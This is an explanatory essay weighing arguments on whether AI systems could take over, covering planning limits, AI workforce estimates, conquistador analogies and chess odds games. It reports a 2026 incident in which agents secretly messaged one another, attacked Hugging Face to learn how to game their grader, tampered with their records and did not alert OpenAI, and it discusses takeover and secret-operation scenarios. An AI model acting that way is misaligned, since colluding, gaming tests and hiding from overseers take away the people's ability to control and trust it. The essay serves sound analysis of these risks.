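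Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if there were a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several important fields, AIs with such goals were far more useful than AIs without them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument. If the second were false, people could use AIs without long-term goals to keep up with the powerful one, for example by making sensitive computer systems much harder to hack. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They don't expect the all-AI firm to have much of an advantage.

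Their main reason is that skill at processing information matters less as plans get longer. Like Sotala, they compare societies to the weather. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but for a particular day next year it can do little better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. If companies and countries are just as hard to predict far ahead, an elaborate ten-year plan will work no better than a simple one. This is an argument for a permanent ceiling, since a better mind would face the same uncertainty.

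Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. The average doctor scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 88% of men. The average member of parliament scored about 0.7 above it, and the average head of a company with at least 250 employees about 0.85, though these chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

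These figures are fairly weak evidence, because they show whom voters and company boards choose rather than who would do the job best. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. But the scores also rise with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. Intelligence therefore seems somewhat useful even to people who plan years ahead. Tetlock's superforecasters, who saw further into the future than other people, also support this. The Swedish tests also cannot show what a mind far beyond the human range would do.

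Barak and Edelman add that long-term planners would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and gets a reward when it succeeds. If every step of a task carries a 1% risk of reaching a dead end, the system will finish 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will rarely have a success to learn from. It also can't rerun a year of politics the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. This obstacle has become smaller since 2022. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though a day is still far shorter than the years a takeover plan might need. The difficulty of training is a reason to expect delay, but better methods could remove it.

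Barak and Edelman also argue that people could get much of the benefit of an AI's thinking without obeying it blindly, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. It took thousands of years for anyone to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. An AI adviser could similarly explain how a decision would raise a company's sales. But an AI chief executive might propose something like giving up the queen in chess, which can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. They doubt that a sensible board would follow such advice on trust. However, boards already act on the hunches of successful human executives, and they might come to trust an AI in the same way if it had been right many times.

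Two readers raised further objections on the Barak and Edelman page. One pointed out that an AI would only need to find one long-term plan that gave it a large advantage. The other said that scientists can pursue a programme for decades, while many politicians look no further than the next election. If the second reader is right, the Swedish comparison between professions doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

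Lee has a simpler version of the argument that people can keep up. Someone playing against a chess program can run another copy and play the moves it recommends, which gives them an even chance of winning. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI", and expects rival companies to catch up with any leader within months. This is a good reply to the picture of one machine against unaided humans, but it requires the second-best AI to be trustworthy and not too far behind, and people to realise they are in a contest and ask for advice in time.

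### From capability to power

Chess is misleading in another way, because both players start with equal forces. A rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Lee points out that scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained much political power. Building atomic bombs and reading German messages took resources that only governments could mobilise, so politicians stayed in charge of scientists who were cleverer than they were.

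Narayanan and Kapoor base a general theory on this difference between capability and power. They prefer to stop capability from turning into power. For instance, a company can give an AI access only to what it needs for a particular task, and install safeguards that shut it down automatically when something goes wrong. Those who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving AI the right goals, because they generally expect a sufficiently capable AI to gain power whatever anyone does.

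They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

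Learning is slower still when mistakes can do serious harm. After a few hours of playing against itself, a program called AlphaZero could play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

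Narayanan extended the argument to superintelligence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing in a laboratory can replace them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it could not escape them by improving its own design.

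The main opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will improve itself until such arguments about what it can't do become irrelevant. The two sides disagree partly about which limits greater skill could overcome. A brilliant AI might reduce the number of clinical trials needed, but it could not finish a five-year study of patients in a week. Narayanan acknowledges that the theory might fail after a sudden break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement.

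Slow adoption is a better argument about the economy than about masterminds. A factory has to reorganise before it can benefit from AI, but a thief can break into a company's computers without waiting for the company to reorganise. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not continue to behave like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although weapons are an obvious source of power. Their theory mostly predicts a delay, as they still expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

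### When people can say no

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes a limit that would remain even if an AI had all the knowledge it needed. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. But people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street. The finance minister has other priorities. In many places armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and will use violence against anyone who interferes. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

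This is probably too strong, because some cities have built good water systems despite similar opposition. Politicians compensate the losers, make deals and wait for a crisis, and an AI might help them do this better. One of Fukuyama's readers added that people who see others living better can force their governments to act. Fukuyama is also writing about building things, which usually takes the agreement of many people, and someone who wanted to do harm would need much less. Still, conflicting interests would be a lasting obstacle for any AI that needs people's consent, however well it understood those people.

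How long that obstacle lasts depends on whether people keep the power to refuse. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whatever the AI's goals were. In the 2026 talk, he says preventing it will take hard political work. Some of the outside limits on AI therefore last only if people choose to maintain them.

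Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to discourage recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. But car crashes are public, and it is usually clear whose car was involved. A company that gave an AI a little more authority every month might see only higher profits for years. Patel doubts that any AI will win power by outthinking everyone else, but expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary competition. Governments and other companies would then have good reasons to use the automated firms. In Fukuyama's city, the finance minister might ask an AI to write the budget, so the AI might never need to outwit the minister.

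## The case that no mastermind is needed

AIs might overpower humanity without outwitting anyone, by being numerous, fast and willing to work together, much as an army can win with ordinary soldiers. Karnofsky made this argument in 2022 on Cold Takes, and many of the objections to the mastermind picture don't defeat it. If persuasion has tight limits and ten-year plans rarely work, a lone genius would struggle, but several hundred million competent workers might still succeed.

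Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AIs with roughly human abilities have joined together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would want to for other essays. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He compares these AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. Few people would be much reassured that these attackers had no bodies on Earth.

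### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky's estimate depends on the difference between two costs. Developing an AI system, which researchers call training it, takes an enormous amount of computing. Running the finished system takes far less, just as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows but anyone can run it on a laptop. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10³⁰ basic calculations, and that one copy would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

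10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. Whoever trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and more than 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. It is about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people.

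The arithmetic is right, but it gives the total amount of work, and how many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If training took three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies for the next three months. If it took two years, they could run only about 160 million at a time.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run a model was ten times the figure Karnofsky used, and that change alone would cut the total to about 32 million. But Karnofsky points out that using all of the report's central estimates would raise the total, because they also assume that training takes more computing power. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an online post, explains why more computing power for training tends to mean more copies. If developers double both a model's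 size and its training data, training takes about four times as much computing power, but running the model takes only about twice as much, so the computing power used for training could run twice as many copies.

This relationship weakens if developers improve AI by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that a rapid shift to this approach would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing to work at a human level, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become three million.

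*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the hardware to run about seven million digital workers, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 400,000 and about 300 million. Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure GPT-5 was doing the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needed far more than 240,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human work. Measured by tasks completed, it was doing the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people.

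These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so they were not equivalent to seven million human employees. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the estimated needs of a human brain, which is close to what Karnofsky did, would have given only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's figure is best read as a rough 2022 estimate of what might be possible in 2036. It suggests that the first human-level AI could quickly become a very large workforce, but it is too rough to distinguish a workforce of three million from one of 300 million.

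A company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, and each would finish a year's human thinking in about a week. That speed is far below the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares think physics would allow.

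Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

### What the copies would depend on

A workforce of this size would be hard to use. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to decide what each should do and who should check the results. A thousand researchers are harder to coordinate than a thousand mining robots, because researchers have to do things in the right order and avoid repeating one another's work. AIs could manage other AIs, and companies would probably have had years of practice with smaller numbers. But many of the copies' ideas would still have to go through laboratories, factories and regulators before they were useful.

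The copies would also need chips and electricity, which people own. At 2021 prices, the computing for Karnofsky's training run would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the price halved every three years, it would still cost about $300 billion in 2036. Governments would be unlikely to ignore a project of that size, and they might well pay for much of it. They would then want the machines to work on weapons, surveillance and the supply of raw materials, leaving less computing for the scientific research and financial trading that Karnofsky has in mind.

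Competition between countries makes it less likely that one organisation would have hundreds of millions of AI workers to itself. The United States already limits the sale of advanced chips to China. A country that saw a rival getting close to human-level AI might try to sabotage the project or steal the results, and the first country to succeed might keep its lead for only a year or two. But a government that feared sabotage would also put its machines in guarded sites with their own power supply. Karnofsky thinks rebellious AIs would need a place where people could not switch them off, and such a site might be one.

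Karnofsky gives several other reasons to doubt that people could switch the machines off. By the time anyone wanted to, AIs might be working throughout the economy, and some might be operating robots and weapons. They might also find human allies who would rent computers for them. If people had deliberately created only a few AIs, an escaped one would have plenty of unused computing power on which to run copies of itself. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions have them too, and that people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

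This is the least certain part of his argument. Like the mastermind picture, it relies on deception and recruitment, and friction would affect both. But it doesn't require an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Ordinary criminals and rebels also hide their activities and find helpers, and hundreds of millions of AIs could make many attempts.

Maintenance is a harder problem, because chips wear out and power stations need repairs. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed watching for the point at which a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She guesses that AIs today depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about how quickly that number will fall. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, the journalist who doubted that a superintelligence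 could control complex systems, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and thinks it might never happen. He expects robots to do 99% of many jobs while people do the last 1%, and those people will have to be on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile.

If Lee is right, AIs that killed everyone in the next few decades would soon stop working too. That is a good reason to doubt early extinction, at least if the AIs care about their own survival. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food and mend their roads. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doesn't think people would put up with it. Cotra would like someone to track how many people AIs still need. Once that number is down to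 a few thousand, AIs could keep going with a small group who were willing to help or too frightened to refuse.

### Whether the copies would act together

Three hundred million AIs that worked for rival companies and got in one another's way would be much less dangerous than the same number with a common plan. Karnofsky assumes a common plan, and he uses that assumption to answer people who hope that AIs with many different owners would keep one another in check. He argues that if the AIs side with each other, it doesn't matter how many companies and governments own them.

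Copies of one model might cooperate easily, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do. But humans are also very similar, and they often fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. Until recently, there was little evidence about whether AIs would cooperate without being told to.

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, a very difficult test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, a model it had built for research and did not intend to release drove most of this activity.

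OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another in less than a week. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that marked the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how that program worked.

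The agents divided up the work. One became an organiser and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the group would learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages some hours before the attack quickly joined in.

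Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. This bears on whether people can rely on some AIs to warn them about others, though nobody had assigned these agents to keep watch.

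The incident is good evidence that AIs can form a large organisation without a genius to lead it and without anyone asking them to. It also shows how badly such an organisation can perform. Agents got into conflicts and duplicated work, and in the week that Wijk and colleagues studied, they never found a general way to fool the marking program. Their biggest mistake was to believe that the program would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed those answers in and passed. Instead, over a thousand agents spent days trying to get around the check. Copies of the same model may agree easily even when they are wrong.

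In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, which mostly involved single agents, to a full AI takeover. She meant how serious the agents' behaviour had become, not that a takeover was more than 50% likely. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting secret operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer and more capable models as the company hands more of its work to those models.

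Some of Cotra's readers were less sure. One asked how the agents would take over, since few of the obvious means seemed likely to exist within six months. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that cooperation and concealment had turned out to help. That may well be true, but it isn't very comforting, because agents trying hard to complete other tasks might also find cooperation and concealment useful.

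Knowledge of the incident is limited. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI systems to read most of it, and those systems often made mistakes. Some agents had also tampered with parts of their own records. It is fairly clear, though, that the agents never gained resources of their own. They ran on OpenAI's computers, their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

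### Conquerors with small armies

AIs that couldn't count on such generous support would have to make up for it with skill. History offers a few cases of people who did something similar. Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described three conquerors from Spain and Portugal who took large parts of the world within a few years:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
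- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at their first meeting and ruled through him for months.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean in order to control its trade, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

Better weapons helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more experience of this kind of war. The Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might be able to take over by being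 somewhat better than its opponents, as Cortés was, without godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

The biggest complication is that Cortés relied on local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local warriors. Many of the warriors hated Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. A small group did end up in charge of a very large coalition, though it did not defeat the empire alone. Kokotajlo suggests that something similar could happen with AI. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might be the real rulers by the end.

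Disease is another common explanation. Smallpox killed a great many people in Mexico during the war, and a plague and a civil war were already weakening the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if it had destroyed nine-tenths of the defenders' strength in America, they would still have outnumbered the Spanish many times over. But numbers alone don't measure all the damage, because an epidemic that kills rulers and officials can leave the survivors unable to organise themselves.

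Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that limit after reading three long histories. He wrote down predictions before reading one of them, a nineteenth-century account of both conquests, and graded them afterwards. The book supported his view of the role of disease. Smallpox had also ravaged Cortés's allies, and Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before it arrived. Kokotajlo judged that the Spanish would have had at least a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%.

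The results for cunning were less clear. Kokotajlo had expected to find the Aztecs worse at diplomacy, but he couldn't decide whether they were. They also knew more about Cortés than Kokotajlo had expected. But they lacked experience of horses, cannons and European tactics, and learned about these mostly by losing battles. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had spoken to Cortés in person. This suggests that knowledge of earlier conquests mattered more than quick wits. The people opposing an AI could read everything written about past conflicts, just as the AI could.

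Ships mattered more than the battles first suggest. Cortés had a small fleet built on the lake around the Aztec capital, and Kokotajlo came to think it may have been necessary for victory. Afonso's campaign depended on good ships from the start. Ocean-going ships also explain much of the Europeans' advantage in experience, because they let Europeans meet one society after another and learn from each, while the people they met stayed where they were.

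The invaders did not win everywhere. The Portuguese conquered nothing of note in China or Japan, and the Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, than with the Aztecs or the Incas. Some historians think the early conquests were shallower than the traditional story suggests, because most people in the new empires saw little of their Spanish rulers for a long time. These cases show that a small group with unfamiliar weapons can sometimes take over a much larger society that is already divided. They are weaker evidence about the mastermind, which starts with no weapons.

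### Chess with a piece missing

Chess odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, show more exactly how far skill can replace resources. They also partly answer Lee's complaint that chess is misleading because both sides start with equal forces.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program, and its developers have trained versions of it to play from a losing position. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on his home computers. On the official rating scale, a strong club player has about 2000 points, a typical grandmaster about 2500, and the best players in the world about 2800.

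Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports on three matches between the program and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games that a group of mostly young players in Israel played against the program in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on a challenge in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat the program over a series of fast games. The program gave up its queen in these games, while its opponent gave up only a knight.

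| The program gives up | Time for each player | Human side | Result for the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fast ("blitz") | Nakamura | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
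| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | Very fast ("bullet") | Nakamura | Drew the match | Kaufman |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. More than 400 of the games at that speed were against masters and grandmasters, and apart from Xiong and one runner-up, who lost 32–25, nobody came close to an even score. A decade ago, most chess players would have thought it absurd that a grandmaster with an extra rook could lose a match.

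Time makes a large difference, however. With a rook missing, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters, but only like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The gap is about 600 points, and a player who is *d* points stronger should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) on average, or about 97% when *d* is 600. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The program still moved at blitz speed in the slow games and played up to 12 opponents at once, so it might have done better with more time per move.

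Other matches show the same pattern. The grandmaster Awonder Liang, rated 2687, started with an extra knight in 14 games against the chess engine Leela, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes a side, and won one and drew three of the other four. Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played eight slow games with an extra knight and narrowly won the match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, an online discussion of the games.

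The program wins by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody given an extra rook beat it unless a chess engine rated their play at least 97% accurate. Its skill therefore helps it most when people have to decide quickly. Governments facing a hostile AI might have months to think, or only a few minutes during an attack on their computers, and the chess results suggest that the time available could matter as much as how clever the AI was.

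The chess handicaps are also much smaller than they look. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. One side's pieces add up to 39 points, not counting the king, which is never captured. A player without a queen still has 30 points, or about 77% of the total, while Cortés arrived with roughly a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had. A perfect player with only a king and two pawns would lose to almost any adult who knew the game and had a full set of pieces. Skill can make up for a missing rook, but not for every disadvantage, and a mastermind with only an internet connection might start with far too little to win.

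Chess would be weak evidence about the world even with a fairer handicap. Both players see the whole board and know every legal move, and Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. A would-be conqueror gets very little practice and has to act on bad information. Its opponents can also refuse to play, change the rules or ask another AI for help, none of which Nakamura could do. But an AI in the real world could win over some of its opponents' supporters, as Cortés did, or do something its opponents had never thought of.

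## Does failing to imagine a method show that there is none?

Sceptics often argue that an AI could not do a certain thing because nobody can describe how it would. Someone who reads Ord's route to world domination, for instance, may notice that the last step is only a list of possibilities and conclude that no such step exists. This everyday reasoning often works. If three plumbers can't think of a way to run a pipe through a wall, there probably isn't one. The reasoning is less reliable when the people who have looked know much less than whoever will make the attempt, or when they have looked in only a few places.

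### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict its every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it often would. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state as being less confident about an agent's actions and more confident about their result. The novelist Vinge had the same problem when he tried to write a story about a superhuman character.

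A thought experiment shows that this combination is consistent. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think every legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same expectations about the next move from both programs, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. You would also think that a surprising move from Deep Blue probably meant it had found something you missed, while one from RandomBlue was probably a blunder.

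Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea to any field too complicated for perfect play. One reader objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone who checked one position every second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The principle is therefore about what people can predict in the time they have.

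*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turned the idea into a short proof. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than guessing. A club player can often tell what a grandmaster will do when only one move avoids checkmate.

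The proof also doesn't establish whether the superintelligence would succeed. Chess players expect to lose to Deep Blue because they know that the game can be won from the starting position and have seen the program win. Nobody has seen an AI start with an internet connection and take over a country. Vingean uncertainty is a good answer to someone who demands the exact steps of such a takeover, but it is not by itself a reason to think that one could succeed.

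### Fields too large to search

A patient child can list every strategy in tic-tac-toe, so a strategy missing from the list does not exist. In most of life we can't make such a list. The online reference entry *rich domain* calls a field of action rich if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know about how it works does not let us easily rule outcomes out. It also sketches a scale that runs from tic-tac-toe, as a purely formal game, through chess and go to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

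Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that even chess becomes rich when people play it in a room, because a player can bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. The article argues that real problems are nearly always like this because most things affect many other things. But not every effect is useful. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, and the article accepts that an AI could hardly steer anything that way.

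In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a field when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent doesn't have to be cleverer than us to be uncontainable, because an AI that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by looking where they rarely look. Yudkowsky suggests that this explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things.

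A more worrying possibility is strong cognitive uncontainability, which means that an agent can win by means we would not recognise as workable even if we were shown them in advance. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running cold river water over a nearby surface, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates or that compressing the vapour lets it release that heat elsewhere.

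No agent could be uncontainable in this way at everything, since it could do nothing surprising in a formal game of tic-tac-toe. But the entry *strong uncontainability* says that for most practical problems, nobody in the tenth century could have verified today's best solution. Yampolskiy quotes the resulting argument that, because every earlier generation lacked important facts about the world, it would be odd if ours were the first to have them all.

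This argument is persuasive that unknown facts exist, but less so about how an AI would learn them. If the AI needed experiments, as Kelly argued about ageing, it would also need laboratories, and the people who ran them might learn the same facts.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist Wolpert (2022) suggests that human language, which helps us think, is very limited and may limit what we can imagine. If so, some methods might be beyond us even if we had all the relevant facts. Nobody can give an example of such a method, because they would have to imagine it first.

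### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Experts have often declared something impossible shortly before someone did it. Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, divided these mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the necessary facts but won't accept what they imply. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible, although Clarke noted that pioneers such as George Cayley and Octave Chanute had already written down the basic facts of aeronautics.

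In a failure of imagination, an expert reasons well enough from known facts but doesn't allow for important facts that are still unknown. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight. Clarke also used the term for people who could not imagine what an invention was for. The chief engineer of the British post office, for example, said Britain didn't need the telephone because there were plenty of messenger boys.

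Clarke picked these examples because the experts were wrong. A fair count would also include the experts who were right, but they are written about less often. For example, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has ever built one. A general law of nature now supports that decision. Newcomb's argument was much weaker because it covered only the materials, machinery and forces known at the time, and he could not show that there were no others.

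### What known physics rules out

A good enough law can rule out a result without anyone having to imagine the methods. An engine that runs on heat, for example, can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of that heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of its hot side and *T*c that of its cold side, both measured from absolute zero. For a steam engine with steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 62.5%. No superintelligence could beat this limit with a cleverer engine, so nobody needs to examine its designs.

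*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* applies this reasoning to the whole energy industry. A superintelligence would have to get its energy from the sun, the Earth or the moon and move it to where it was needed. According to the essay, the physics is so well understood that whatever the machine built would probably be something people had at least considered. To design a fusion power plant, it would start from known ways of confining hot gas, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve them. This seems right for energy, but people understand the physics of power stations much better than the behaviour of a government or an army.

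Even a well-established law may rule out less than it seems to. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital contributors who were confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold using ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions can't do this, but physicists at CERN have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in a particle collider. The early steps in Ord's scenario, such as theft and bribery, break no physical law, so we can't use physics to show that they would fail.

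The essay on forecasting superintelligence draws another argument from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without any knowledge of human games. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Researchers who looked inside it found that it calculated many of the same things human players do, such as which side had the more valuable pieces. It played better than people but found no secret shortcut to winning, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against the leading conventional program.

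One reader replied that go, which has many more possibilities than chess, looks different. The reader suggested comparing the best programs at tic-tac-toe, chess and go, then extrapolating to still richer fields. Doing so would lead us to expect more surprises from a superintelligence than chess alone does. The suggestion is reasonable, though three board games are not much to extrapolate from.

The essay's forecast about chess has partly failed. It estimated that AlphaZero without its queen would be about 1,000 rating points weaker than a typical grandmaster, who should then reliably crush it. But Leela, playing without a queen, drew a very fast match with Nakamura. Although the estimate was careful and chess is one of the most studied games in the world, the estimate missed how much special training and a fast clock could change.

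A more general complaint is that people can defend any claim by appealing to unimagined methods. If a critic shows that one takeover plan would fail, a believer can always reply that a superintelligence would think of another, so refuting plans would never count against the belief, however many were refuted.

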